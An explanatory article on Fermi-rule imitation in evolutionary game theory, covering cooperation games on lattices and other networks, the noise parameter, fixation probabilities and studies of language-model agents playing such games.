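# Fermi-rule imitation on networks as a model of cooperation among AI agents

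## Cooperation games on networks and the meaning of copying

Fermi-rule imitation is a method for simulating how behaviour spreads through a population. Each agent sits on a network and plays a simple game with its neighbours. From time to time, an agent compares its payoff with that of one neighbour, and it is more likely to copy the neighbour's behaviour the more the neighbour's payoff exceeds its own. Physicists, biologists and economists use the rule to study how cooperation can survive among self-interested individuals. More recently, researchers have applied it to populations of AI agents, including language-model agents, programs in which a large language model chooses the actions.

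The Fermi rule belongs to evolutionary game theory. Classical game theory assumes that players reason perfectly and work out the best move at once. Szabó and Fáth's review, *Evolutionary games on graphs*, describes the evolutionary version as one in which players have limited reasoning and adjust their behaviour over time, so the theorist has to specify how they adjust. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, concluded that details of the update rule and of the interactions change the results qualitatively. A prediction about AI agents that rests on the Fermi rule may therefore be wrong if the agents change their behaviour in some other way.

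### Three games from four payoffs

Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each earns the reward R. If both defect, each earns the punishment P. If only one defects, the defector earns the temptation T and the cooperator earns the sucker's payoff S. The ranking of these four payoffs determines which game they are playing.

| Game | Order | Example values | When cooperating pays better |
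|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | T=5, R=3, P=1, S=0 | Never |
| Snowdrift game | T > R > S > P | T=5, R=3, S=1, P=0 | When fewer than a third of opponents cooperate |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | R=5, T=3, P=1, S=0 | When more than a third of opponents cooperate |

A short calculation gives the last column. Let x be the share of opponents who cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator earns 3x on average and a defector earns 5x + (1 − x) = 4x + 1, which is larger for every x. The game is a dilemma because both players would still prefer mutual cooperation (3 each) to mutual defection (1 each).

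In the snowdrift game, two drivers sit on either side of a blocked road. Each would rather let the other shovel, but shovelling alone is better than staying stuck. A cooperator now earns 2x + 1 and a defector 5x, which are equal at x = 1/3. Defecting earns more above that share of cooperators and cooperating earns more below it, so a population in which the higher-earning behaviour spreads settles into a mixture of the two.

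With these numbers, the stag hunt also has its balance point at one third, but the population moves away from it. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while a hunter who goes after smaller game always catches something. *Networks beyond pairwise interactions* (2020) describes two stable outcomes of the game in pure strategies, full cooperation and full defection. Which one a population reaches depends on where it starts.

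Cimini and Sánchez (2014), in *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks*, identify the temptation to cheat (T > R) and the fear of being cheated (S < P) as the two pressures against cooperation. The prisoner's dilemma has both. The snowdrift game has only the temptation and the stag hunt has only the fear, so cooperation is easier to sustain in those games.

Researchers usually reduce the four payoffs to one adjustable number, because four are awkward to vary in a simulation. In 1992, Martin Nowak and Robert May set R = 1, T = b, and P = S = 0, with b above 1. This game is now called the weak prisoner's dilemma because a player facing a defector earns nothing whether it cooperates or defects, so defecting no longer beats cooperating in every case. According to Szabó and Fáth, Nowak and May found the same qualitative behaviour on a lattice when they made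 S slightly negative, which restores the strict ordering P > S.

Some work on AI agents also uses this form. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents 7 units for mutual cooperation, 10 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 otherwise. Dividing these payoffs by 7 gives a weak prisoner's dilemma with b of about 1.43.

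The other common form is the donation game. A cooperator incurs a cost c to give the other player a benefit b, with b larger than c, and a defector gives nothing, so R = b − c, T = b, S = −c and P = 0. If a share x of opponents cooperate, a cooperator earns xb − c on average and a defector earns xb, so the defector always earns c more. *Game theory and physics* (Hauert and Szabó, 2005) divides every payoff by b − c, which gives R = 1, T = 1 + r, S = −r and P = 0. The payoffs then depend only on r = c/(b − c), the ratio of the cost of cooperating to its net benefit.

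The letter b means different things in different games, so comparing results across papers can be misleading. In the weak prisoner's dilemma, b is the payoff a defector gets from exploiting a cooperator, and raising it makes cooperation harder. In the donation game, b is the benefit a cooperator provides, and raising it while c stays fixed makes cooperation easier.

### Networks, and why clusters help

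A network consists of nodes, which here are agents, and edges, which link them. Two agents joined by an edge are neighbours, and an agent's degree is its number of neighbours. Separate networks can determine who plays with whom and who can copy whom, but most studies use the same network for both.

The baseline for comparison is a well-mixed population, in which any agent is equally likely to meet any other. The calculations with x above assumed one. Three kinds of network recur in the literature:

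- A lattice is a regular grid. On a square lattice each agent usually has four neighbours (up, down, left and right) or eight if the diagonals count. Simulations often join opposite edges of the grid so that no agent sits at a border.
- A random regular graph also gives every agent the same degree, but the links run to partners drawn at random from the whole population. Two neighbours of one agent are then seldom neighbours of each other.
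- A scale-free network has very unequal degrees. The share of agents with degree z falls off roughly as z to the power −γ, with γ typically between 2 and 3. At γ = 3, agents with twice the degree are eight times rarer. Most agents have few links and a handful, the hubs, have very many.

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues used a lattice of 625 agents with four neighbours each and a second network of 604 agents with between 2 and 16 neighbours each.

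A fixed network can help cooperators because it lets them keep meeting one another. For example, suppose a three-by-three block of cooperators is surrounded by defectors on a large square lattice, where each agent has four neighbours. Each agent plays the weak prisoner's dilemma with its neighbours and adds up its earnings from the four games. The cooperator at the centre of the block has four cooperating neighbours and earns 4. Those in the middle of each side earn 3, and those at the corners earn 2. Each defector bordering the block has one cooperating neighbour and earns b, and all other defectors earn 0. As long as b is below 2, every cooperator earns more than every defector.

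If the same nine cooperators are scattered so that none touches another, each earns 0, while every defector next to one earns at least b. The number of cooperators and the game are the same as before, but anyone copying a neighbour with a higher payoff will now copy a defector.

In the donation game, cooperators also pay for each donation, so the block needs a higher benefit relative to cost. A corner cooperator receives 2b and pays 4c, while the defector beside it receives b, so the corner cooperator comes out ahead only if b is more than 4c. A cooperator in the middle of a side comes out ahead if b is more than 2c. Hauert and Szabó describe the general mechanism as one in which cooperators along the boundary lose to the defectors they face but can make up the loss through gains from inside the cluster.

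However, a single bump in the block's straight boundary can give defectors the advantage. Suppose the defector above the middle of the top side switches to cooperation. It now has one cooperating neighbour and earns 1 in the weak prisoner's dilemma. The defectors to its left and right each touch two cooperators and earn 2b, which is more than the new cooperator earns and more than the 2 earned at the corner below. On EvoLudo, a website of evolutionary-game simulations, clusters of cooperators can expand along straight boundaries but are vulnerable at corners and along rugged edges.

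Even without chance, the outcome in Nowak and May's model depends heavily on the shape of the boundary between cooperators and defectors. Each agent has eight neighbours and always copies the highest scorer in the neighbourhood, itself included. Along a straight front, a cooperator has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5, while the defector facing it has three and earns 3b. The cooperators therefore advance when b is below 5/3. Between 5/3 and 8/3 the front stays still, because the cooperators on it also have cooperating neighbours one row back who earn 8. Above 8/3 the defectors advance. These figures assume that agents do not play against themselves, as they do in one variant of the model.

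Compact clusters are the typical pattern in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. In the snowdrift game, a player does better by doing the opposite of its neighbour, and the simulations in *Seasonal payoff variations and the evolution of cooperation in social dilemmas* (2019) produced checkerboards of cooperators and defectors instead. The checkerboards formed quickly, while clusters took much longer because they need order across the whole lattice.

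### Three things called copying

In Nowak and May's model, an agent either always cooperates or always defects, so copying a neighbour's action is the same as copying its strategy, the rule that produces its moves. This is not true of AI agents. Their strategies may be a page of instructions or a trained neural network, and a single action reveals little of them.

Suppose an agent's prompt tells it to cooperate whenever at least half its neighbours cooperated in the previous round. All of them just defected, so the agent defects too. Another agent that imitates it because of its observed success could copy either the action or the prompt. Copying the action makes the imitator a defector for the moment, while copying the prompt makes it a conditional cooperator that will cooperate again once enough of its neighbours do.

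*Copying an action* means repeating what a neighbour last did. He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026), in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, looked for it in groups of sixteen language-model agents. Over fifteen rounds, the agents searched a grid for the point with the highest payoff, and each could see the past choices and earnings of three neighbours. After the first round, agents chose a point at or very near one that a neighbour had chosen the round before 77% of the time, compared with 54% for people in an earlier experiment.

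That is a lot of apparent copying, but the measure also counts two agents that find the same peak independently. He and colleagues ran search programs that scored about 75% on this measure with no imitation rule, only a statistical estimate of where the payoff was likely to be high. Copying is also easier in this task than in a cooperation game. A good point on the grid is good for everyone who picks it, whereas defection has the highest payoff for an agent surrounded by cooperators and loses its value as the neighbours adopt it.

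*Copying a strategy* means copying everything that produces an agent's actions, whether that is a prompt, program code or trained weights. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), twenty agents answered arithmetic problems for pay and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions given to the language model. When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters' program replaced it with one whose prompt was a reworded copy of that of one of the five most profitable survivors. In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. Strategies clearly spread because they were profitable, but no agent looked at another's earnings and chose to imitate it. The agents received no feedback, and there was no network.

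Language-model agents can also learn from others without copying a strategy. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) describes a simulation with two kinds of population. The rule-based agents copied the numerical parameters of agents with higher payoffs, with small random changes. The language-model agents instead read about observed outcomes, proposed norms in ordinary language and voted on them. Both are social learning, but only the rule-based agents' copying resembles the Fermi rule.

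In *switching assistants*, the imitator is a user who replaces their AI system with one that served someone else better. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 such users. Each had an assistant built on one of three language models and instructed to be either collective or selfish. A user compared payoffs with a randomly chosen peer and used the Fermi rule to decide whether to adopt that peer's model and instruction.

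Users in this simulation copy each other's choice of assistant, but not the assistant's strategy. Willis and colleagues assumed that users can tell each other which assistant they have and how satisfied they are, but not what the assistant does, because they seldom know. A user who switched therefore received a strategy newly drawn from the 512 that the chosen model had written for that instruction in that game. It could behave quite differently from the one that had earned the peer's high payoff. The simulation also omits brand loyalty, switching costs and every other reason besides payoff for preferring an assistant.

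Willis and colleagues wrote the Fermi rule into their simulation, and Pilgrim and colleagues wrote in a replacement rule of their own, so their results show what follows if strategies or assistants spread in those ways. Only He and colleagues measured something the agents did unprompted, which was to repeat actions in a task with no conflict of interest.

### What a model has to get right

A simulation can resemble a real population in its final level of cooperation, in the path it takes there (for instance, an early fall and then a plateau), or in its decision rule, meaning that simulated agents respond to their neighbours' behaviour and earnings as the real ones do. It can match the final level without following the same path, and it can match both without using the same decision rule.

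Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues give a clear case, although they were testing whether language models can stand in for people. They repeated a large human experiment on the prisoner's dilemma with language-model agents on the same networks. On the lattice, the agents cooperated 29% of the time and the people 37%. In both populations, cooperation started higher, fell in the early rounds and then levelled off. The two cooperation curves had a correlation of 0.61, but their round-to-round changes had a correlation of only 0.28. Part of this agreement comes from selection, because the researchers tried nine language models and kept the one whose overall curve was closest to the human data.

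Individual behaviour matched less well. People varied more in how often they cooperated, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points on the lattice, compared with 7 for the agents. Conditional cooperation, the tendency to cooperate more when more neighbours cooperated in the last round, was often steeper in the agents than in people. On the lattice, the agents' response after a defection sloped in the opposite direction from the human one. The agents therefore produced a broadly human-looking curve with decision rules that people do not use.

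The final level of cooperation is the weakest test of the three. When Cimini and Sánchez ran the Fermi rule with payoffs counting for very little, cooperation stayed near its starting level. A modeller could therefore match an observed level by choosing the right starting point, without explaining anything. *Empirically Grounded Agent-Based Models of Innovation Diffusion* (2016), a review of simulations of how new products spread, describes the same problem in models fitted to overall adoption figures, where many different parameter settings can produce similar curves. The problem also applies to models of people switching assistants, since total user numbers may be all that an outsider can see.

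A wrong decision rule may do little harm to forecasts of the level of cooperation under conditions close to those already observed. It becomes a problem when predicting what would happen if the payoffs or the links between agents changed, because the outcome then depends on how each agent reacts. For the Fermi rule, the question is which of the three levels it gets right in a population of AI agents, and whether the answer is the same for actions, strategies and assistants.

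## The Fermi rule and its noise parameter

In a simulation, the Fermi rule is a short loop:

1. The program picks one agent at random.
2. It picks one of that agent's neighbours, each with equal probability.
3. It works out what both agents earn from the games with their current neighbours.
4. The agent adopts the neighbour's strategy with probability p = 1/(1 + exp[(own payoff − neighbour's payoff)/K]).

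The program then starts again with another random agent. If the two agents hold the same strategy, the step changes nothing. One unit of time usually consists of as many updates as there are agents, so that each agent gets one chance to revise on average. K is the temperature, the amount of noise in the decision. Many papers use its inverse, the selection intensity β = 1/K.

Take a weak prisoner's dilemma on a square lattice with b = 1.05. A defector with two cooperating neighbours earns 2.1. One of those two has three cooperating neighbours of its own and earns 3. If the program picks this pair, the probability of copying depends on the gap of 0.9 relative to K:

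| K | Defector copies cooperator | Cooperator copies defector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |
| 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 1.2 | 0.68 | 0.32 |

The last column shows the case where the program picks the cooperator to revise its strategy and the defector as the agent it may copy. At K = 1.2, the cooperator switches to defection about a third of the time, even though cooperation has the higher payoff.

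If the defector does copy its neighbour, it will earn 2, slightly less than before. It won't earn the neighbour's 3 because it still has only two cooperating neighbours. The neighbour it copied now earns 4. Agents under the Fermi rule react to what another agent earned in a different position on the network, without estimating what the strategy would earn in their own.

### Where the rule came from

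The formula entered game theory as part of a rule that did not involve copying. Blume (1993), in *The Statistical Mechanics of Strategic Interaction*, studied players on a lattice who interact with a few neighbours and revise their strategies with some randomness. Under what economists now call the logit rule, a player picks each of its options with a probability proportional to exp(payoff/K), where the payoff is what that option would earn if its neighbours kept their current strategies. With two options, the chance of switching is 1/(1 + exp[(current payoff − payoff after switching)/K]). This is the same curve as in the Fermi rule, but the second payoff is the one the player would earn by switching, rather than a neighbour's.

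Cooperating would lower the example defector's payoff from 2.1 to 2, so at K = 0.1 it switches with probability 0.27 under the logit rule, compared with 0.9999 under the Fermi rule. Amaral, Perc and colleagues (2017) ran both rules on the same lattices in *Role-separating ordering in social dilemmas controlled by topological frustration*. In the weak prisoner's dilemma, some cooperation survived under the logit rule however large the temptation. This is because a defector surrounded by defectors earns nothing either way and so switches to cooperation half the time, whereas under imitation it has no cooperator to copy.

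The version with copying dates from 1998, when Szabó and Tőke modified Nowak and May's model in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*. They let randomly chosen players revise one at a time, compare themselves with one random neighbour and copy that neighbour with the probability given above. They included K to permit irrational choices, and it sets the range of payoff gaps within which such choices typically occur. They chose this rule because they wanted a model that suited an approximation method that calculates how often each arrangement of strategies appears on clusters of up to six sites.

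In *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006) then removed the lattice. In their model, which they named pairwise comparison, the two individuals can come from anywhere in the population. This let them derive a formula, valid at any selection intensity, for the probability that a strategy takes over the population. Earlier results of this kind used the Moran process, in which individuals reproduce in proportion to their fitness, and covered only weak selection, where payoffs slightly bias an otherwise random choice of whom to copy.

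The curve was mathematically convenient and behaved sensibly at both extremes, but neither paper derived it from observations of how anyone imitates. Whether AI agents follow it is therefore an open empirical question.

### What physics lends and what it does not

In physics, the Fermi function gives the probability that an electron occupies a state of a given energy at a given temperature. Glauber dynamics, a way to simulate the Ising model of a magnet, is closer to the copying rule. Each site of a lattice has a spin that points up or down, and the spin flips with a probability that depends on the resulting change in energy divided by the temperature. Replacing the drop in energy with a gain in payoff turns Glauber dynamics into the two-option logit rule.

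For the logit rule, the analogy holds in potential games, where a single function V, the potential, changes by exactly as much as the payoff of whichever player switches. A two-player game has a potential if the switching players' gains add up to zero around every loop of four switches. In the symmetric games used here, starting from mutual cooperation, the first player switches to defection (a gain of T − R), the second follows (P − S), the first returns to cooperation (S − P) and the second does too (R − T). These gains add up to zero whatever the payoffs, so the prisoner's dilemma, the snowdrift game and the stag hunt are all potential games.

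*Evolutionary potential games on lattices* (Szabó and Borsos, 2015) explains that under the logit rule, the population settles into a Boltzmann distribution, in which each arrangement of strategies appears with a probability proportional to exp(V/K). Each change of strategy then occurs as often as its reverse, a property called detailed balance. Theorists can therefore use standard results from equilibrium physics without running simulations.

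Imitation breaks detailed balance because the last defector in a population can copy a cooperating neighbour, but no cooperator can then copy defection from anyone. *Universality of weak selection* (Wu, Altrock and colleagues, 2010) describes the Fermi process as closely related to Glauber dynamics and proposes a mapping onto the Ising model. The resemblance holds for a single step but fails over the long run, because a finite magnet above zero temperature always leaves a uniform state eventually, while a population that only copies never does.

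Payoff levels cause another mismatch. Amaral and colleagues proved that a magnet with two adjustable parameters, the coupling between spins and an external field, cannot reproduce the snowdrift game's four payoffs in the right order. This matters little under the logit rule, which uses only the differences T − R and S − P, because two parameters are enough to fit two differences. But under the Fermi rule on a network, an agent compares its payoff with that of a neighbour who may have more cooperators around it. Adding 1 to both R and T would change who copies whom, although it gives neither agent a new reason to cooperate or defect.

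For these reasons, K in the Fermi rule is a temperature in name only. Szabó and Borsos write that it might represent fluctuating payoffs, mistakes in decision-making, or the risk a player accepts in the hope of finding something better, and that it could differ between individuals. The formula is the same in each case, so fitting K cannot identify which of these produced the noise.

### The two limits

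As K grows, the probability of copying approaches 1/2 whatever the payoffs. Strategies still spread, but only by chance, which biologists call neutral drift. Weak selection is the regime just short of this limit, where the probability is approximately 1/2 + β × (neighbour's payoff − own payoff)/4. With β = 0.01 and the payoff gap of 0.9 from the example, the probability is 0.502.

As K approaches zero, the curve becomes a step, so an agent always copies a neighbour with a higher payoff and never copies one with a lower payoff. When payoffs are equal, the probability of copying is exactly 1/2 for every K above zero, and it stays 1/2 in the limit. Szabó and Tőke's rule for K = 0 differs, because it allows copying only when the neighbour's payoff is strictly higher. Traulsen and Hauert (2009) point out in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* that only the order of the payoffs matters in this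 limit. A neighbour who is ahead by a thousandth of a point is as certain to be copied as one who is ahead by a hundred points.

The zero-temperature limit differs from the rule in Nowak and May's 1992 model, where all agents simultaneously copy the highest earner in their whole neighbourhood. *Opportunistic Migration in Spatial Evolutionary Games* (2013) treats the Fermi rule and "imitation of the best" as separate update rules, and they can give opposite results.

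At b = 1.8, for instance, a straight front stays still under Nowak and May's rule, although the cooperators on it earn 5 and the defectors facing them earn 5.4. Under the Fermi rule at zero temperature, a cooperator on the front compares itself with one random neighbour. Three of its eight neighbours are defectors earning 5.4, so it switches with probability 3/8. Defectors on the front cannot switch to cooperation, because the cooperators they touch earn only 5, so defection advances.

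Even at zero temperature, chance decides which agent revises and which neighbour it looks at, so a straight front soon becomes ragged, which favours defectors. Szabó and Tőke compared their model with a deterministic version in which agents also play against themselves. In that version, cooperators could advance along straight lines at b between 1.8 and 2. With Fermi copying, cooperators had died out before b reached 1.4 at all three temperatures they tried, the lowest being K = 0.02.

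### A well-mixed population

A short calculation using a mean-field approximation shows what temperature can and cannot change. The approximation leaves out the network and treats every agent as meeting the population average. Let x be the share of cooperators, and let π_C and π_D be the payoffs of a cooperator and a defector.

The number of cooperators rises by one if the program picks a defector to revise (probability 1 − x), picks a cooperator as its model (probability x), and the defector copies:

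x(1 − x) / (1 + exp[−β(π_C − π_D)])

It falls by one if a cooperator copies a defector:

x(1 − x) / (1 + exp[β(π_C − π_D)])

Subtracting the second expression from the first gives the average change per update. For any number z, 1/(1 + e^−z) − 1/(1 + e^z) equals tanh(z/2), an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1 and has the same sign as z. In a large population, this leads to the equation of Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco:

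dx/dt = x(1 − x) tanh[β(π_C − π_D)/2]

In a finite population of N agents there is also a random term of size √(x(1 − x)/N), which disappears as N grows.

Whether cooperation rises or falls depends only on the sign of π_C − π_D. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the difference is 3x − (4x + 1) = −(x + 1). This is negative at every x, so cooperation declines to zero at every finite temperature.

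The temperature K changes only how long this takes. In a donation game with a cost of 1, a defector always earns 1 more than a cooperator. Cooperation falls from 50% to 1% in about 4.6 units of time at K = 0.1 and about 92 at K = 10. Likewise, the balance point in the previous section's snowdrift game stays at one third cooperators at every temperature.

At small β, tanh[β(π_C − π_D)/2] is close to β(π_C − π_D)/2, and the equation becomes the replicator equation, the standard model of selection in very large populations. At large β, tanh is close to −1 or 1, so the size of the payoff gap stops mattering. Where noise changes more than the pace of selection, as on lattices, the cause must be the network's structure or the population's finite size.

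### Fixation in a finite population

In a finite population, chance can carry even a disadvantaged strategy to fixation, the end state in which every agent holds the same strategy. Let φ_k be the probability that k cooperators end up taking over a population of N agents that only copy. Dividing the chance of losing a cooperator by the chance of gaining one, when there are j of them, gives

γ_j = exp[−β(π_C − π_D)]

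The factor x(1 − x) has cancelled out. The step from j to j + 1 cooperators raises the chance of a takeover by γ_j times as much as the step from j − 1 to j did. Since φ_0 = 0 and φ_N = 1, adding up the steps gives

φ_k = (1 + γ_1 + γ_1γ_2 + … + γ_1…γ_(k−1)) / (1 + γ_1 + γ_1γ_2 + … + γ_1…γ_(N−1))

Traulsen and colleagues work through a prisoner's dilemma with R = 3, S = 1, T = 4 and P = 2 in a population of 20. Each agent plays everyone else and keeps its accumulated payoff, the sum over all 19 games. With j cooperators, a cooperator earns 3(j − 1) + (20 − j) = 2j + 17 and a defector earns 4j + 2(19 − j) = 2j + 38. The defector is always ahead by 21, so every γ_j equals exp(21β) and the formula shortens to

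φ_k = (exp[21βk] − 1) / (exp[420β] − 1)

With 10 cooperators at the start, this becomes 1/(1 + exp[210β]). At β = 0 there is no selection, and the chance that cooperators take over is 0.5, their initial share of the population. The chance falls to about 0.11 at β = 0.01 and to below one in a billion at β = 0.1. A single cooperator takes over about once in 280 attempts at β = 0.01, compared with once in 20 at β = 0. Cooperators can therefore take over in a prisoner's dilemma when the population is small and noisy, but only because noise weakens selection against them.

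The difference between a finite population and the equation for x is clearer in the snowdrift game. With T = 4, R = 3, S = 2 and P = 1, the equation predicts a lasting mixture, but a population of 20 that only copies must eventually become all cooperators or all defectors. Traulsen and colleagues found that cooperators took over about 15% of the time at β = 0.05 and about 2% at β = 0.1, and that starting anywhere between 25% and 75% cooperators made little difference. The population can take extremely long to become uniform. According to Traulsen and Hauert, this time grows exponentially with both population size and selection intensity in games of this kind, so a simulation of a large population may show a stable mixture for its entire run.

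### Why K means nothing without the payoff scale

In all these formulas, payoffs appear only as a difference multiplied by β, so multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect as dividing K by ten. In the population of 20, with β fixed at 0.01, raising the payoffs from 3, 1, 4 and 2 to 30, 10, 40 and 20 cuts the cooperators' chance from 0.11 to less than one in a billion.

The same holds for the language-model experiment of Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues. Dividing its payoffs by 7 to compare them with the weak prisoner's dilemma requires dividing K by 7 as well, so K = 0.7 on the original scale becomes K = 0.1.

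Averaging payoffs instead of adding them up also changes the scale. If each of the 20 agents divided its total by its 19 games, the defector's lead would shrink from 21 to about 1.1. At β = 0.1, ten cooperators would then take over about a quarter of the time. Two papers that both report β = 0.1 may therefore describe very different populations if one adds payoffs and the other averages them.

*The evolutionary advantage of guilt* sets β to 1, citing earlier models and experiments with people. That value applies to another setting only if the payoffs are on a similar scale. The formula also predicts that an agent with a fixed K will respond much more sharply to payoff differences when all payoffs are ten times larger. This can be tested on language models, which may not behave this way.

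The exact shape of the curve matters less than its scale, at least under weak selection in a well-mixed population. Wu and colleagues compared the Fermi function with other smooth functions that turn a payoff gap into a probability of copying. Any such function with a positive slope at equal payoffs gives the same fixation probabilities as the Fermi function up to second order in β, once β is rescaled. One variant adds a constant reluctance to copy anyone, which might represent the effort of switching. Copying becomes rarer, but payoffs have up to twice the influence on which strategy takes over. The agreement weakens as selection grows stronger, and it does not extend to networks, where the choice of update rule can determine whether cooperation survives.

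### Exploration

If a population changes strategies only by copying, a strategy that dies out can never return. For example, if users of AI assistants only copied one another, an assistant that lost its last user could never win another, and a new assistant could never get its first. Physicists call a state in which everyone uses the same strategy absorbing, because the population cannot leave it.

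Most models therefore add exploration (biologists call it mutation), where a player changes strategy without copying anyone. In *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, every player starts as an unconditional defector, so copying alone would never change anyone's strategy. A player revising its strategy draws a random new one with probability μ and otherwise considers copying a random role model. Modellers often assume that μ is small, but Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) found in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* that people changed strategy spontaneously more often than in many models.

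With exploration there is no final state, so the relevant measure is the average level of cooperation over a long time. If exploration is very rare, the population is nearly always all cooperators or all defectors, and it occasionally switches from one to the other. In the population of 20 at β = 0.01, a single defector among cooperators is about 54 times as likely to take over as a single cooperator among defectors. The population therefore cooperates a little under 2% of the time.

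Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026), in *The Cooperation Ceiling*, proved that average cooperation under the Fermi rule cannot exceed one half in a well-mixed population if exploration favours neither action and every defector earns more than every cooperator whenever both are present. At β = 0, average cooperation is exactly one half. A simulated population may therefore cooperate 40% of the time because of frequent exploration or high noise, while payoffs only reduce cooperation.

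The limit holds even when cooperating is the better choice for everyone. Suppose two players can each pay 1 into a pot, which is tripled and split equally. If only one pays, that player gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5. The one who kept its money would do better by paying, since both would then get 2. But the Fermi rule compares 0.5 with 1.5, so the contributor is more likely to copy the free-rider than the reverse. The multiplier doesn't affect this comparison, because both players receive the same share of the pot and the gap is always the 1 that the contributor paid. When Foster and colleagues simulated groups of up to eight players, the size of the multiplier had no effect on cooperation under the Fermi rule.

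The proof requires defectors to earn more than cooperators in every mixed population. On a lattice, cooperators inside a cluster can earn more than the defectors around it, so the limit of one half no longer applies.

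## How noise and network structure decide whether cooperation survives

In a well-mixed population, temperature changes only how quickly cooperation disappears from the prisoner's dilemma, but on a lattice it can determine whether cooperation disappears. Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki (2005) measured this effect for the weak prisoner's dilemma in *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices*. Every agent had four neighbours, added up its payoffs from the four games and followed the Fermi rule. Only the temptation b, the temperature K and the pattern of links varied.

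At each temperature K, the researchers looked for the critical b, the temptation above which cooperators die out. In the phase diagram of critical b against K, some cooperators survive indefinitely below the curve, and only defectors remain above it. The researchers used Monte Carlo simulations, in which a program makes the random choices and records the outcome of a long run. The lattices had 400 to 2,000 sites a side, so the largest held four million agents. The largest were needed near the curve, where a smaller population can lose its last cooperators by chance. The final share of cooperators did not depend on the initial share.

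### Why some noise helps on a square lattice

On the square lattice, the critical b is highest at a temperature K of about 0.32 and falls towards 1 as K goes to zero or infinity. Szolnoki, Vukov and Szabó (2009), in *Selection of noise level in strategy adoption for spatial social dilemmas*, give its maximum as 1.078. Cooperators on a square lattice therefore die out at every temperature if the payoff for exploiting a cooperator is more than 7.8% higher than the payoff for mutual cooperation.

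In the experiment by Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues, language-model agents on a square lattice played a game with b of about 1.43, which is above that limit. Their cooperation fell and then levelled off. Agents that only copied each other by the Fermi rule would eventually have stopped cooperating altogether. A high temperature could make that decline too slow to notice in a short experiment, but it could not produce a lasting plateau.

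To see why cooperators need some noise, suppose they fill the lower half of a large square lattice and b is 1.05. A cooperator on the straight front has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3, while the defector facing it has one and earns 1.05. Defectors on the front therefore tend to copy the cooperators below them, and a new row of cooperators starts to form in several places at once.

When a single defector separates two stretches of this new row, it has a cooperator on each side and another below, so it earns 3.15. Because they border a defector, these cooperators have at most three cooperating neighbours each and earn at most 3. At zero temperature, the defector never copies them, but each of them will copy it if the program picks the pair. The gap therefore cannot close, and defection can spread from it into the cluster.

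Moderate noise lets the gap close without undoing the advance elsewhere:

| K | Defector in the gap copies the cooperator below (0.15 behind) | Defector on the straight front copies the cooperator below (1.95 ahead) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0006 | more than 0.9999 |
| 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.998 |
| 10 | 0.496 | 0.549 |

The figures in brackets give the cooperator's payoff relative to the defector's. At K = 0.32, the defector's small payoff advantage in the gap has little effect, while the cooperators' large advantage on the front has almost as much effect as it would without noise. At K = 10, neither advantage has much effect.

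*Effects of strategy-migration direction and noise in the evolutionary spatial prisoner's dilemma* (Wu and Holme, 2009) explains the optimum in the same way. Cooperators on the boundary earn more on average than the defectors there, but the highest payoffs go to defectors with three cooperating neighbours. Without noise, these few defectors have too much influence.

On the payoff scale of the language-model experiment, the optimum would be 2.24 instead of 0.32. With averaged payoffs on the original scale, it would be 0.08.

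Noise has the opposite effect when b is below 1, where the game becomes a form of stag hunt. On the square lattice, Szolnoki and colleagues found that for b between 0.94 and 1, some defectors survive at intermediate temperatures, while cooperators take over completely at lower and higher ones. An intermediate temperature helps whichever strategy would otherwise die out, so it does not always favor cooperation.

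### How triangles replace lucky errors

The kagome lattice consists of triangles that touch at their corners. Each agent belongs to two triangles and again has four neighbours, but the phase diagram is quite different. The critical b is 3/2 at K = 0 and falls steadily towards 1 as K rises.

Vukov, Szabó and Szolnoki (2006), in *Cooperation in noisy case*, explain how triangles let cooperation spread at low noise. Start with one triangle of cooperators among defectors:

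1. Each cooperator earns 2. It also belongs to a second triangle with two defectors, who earn b each.
2. One of these defectors copies the cooperator, since 2 is more than b. The newcomer earns only 1 and may soon switch back.
3. Before it does, the other defector in that triangle touches two cooperators and earns 2b. The original cooperator now earns 3.
4. If b is below 3/2, 3 is more than 2b, so this defector also copies the original cooperator. The second triangle is now complete, and each newcomer earns 2.

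The same steps can then repeat from the new triangle. None of them requires an agent to copy someone with a lower payoff, so this growth works at zero temperature. The second defector can convert because it is linked directly to the original, well-supported cooperator. On a square lattice, two neighbours of the same agent are never linked to each other.

Growth stops where two branches of cooperators come close together, because a defector between them can exploit both. A defector with three cooperating neighbours earns 3b, which again is more than 3. At very low noise on the kagome lattice, Wu and Holme found many isolated clusters of five cooperators, each made of two triangles that share a corner. They estimated the share of cooperators by counting the sites each cluster takes up: five for itself, eight for the defectors next to it, and half of the fourteen sites beyond those, because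 it shares these with other clusters. Cooperators therefore hold five of every 20 sites, or 25%, close to the 25.6% in their simulations.

Vukov and colleagues also compared two random networks in which every agent has four neighbours. One has almost no triangles or other short loops, and the other is made of randomly connected triangles that share only corners.

| Network, four neighbours each | Triangles | Critical b |
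|---|---|---|
| Square lattice | None | Goes to 1 at both extremes of K, with a peak of 1.078 near K = 0.32 |
| Square lattice of four-agent cliques | Only within separate cliques | Almost the same as on the square lattice |
| Random graph without triangles | Practically none | Goes to 1 at both extremes, with a higher peak near K = 0.37 |
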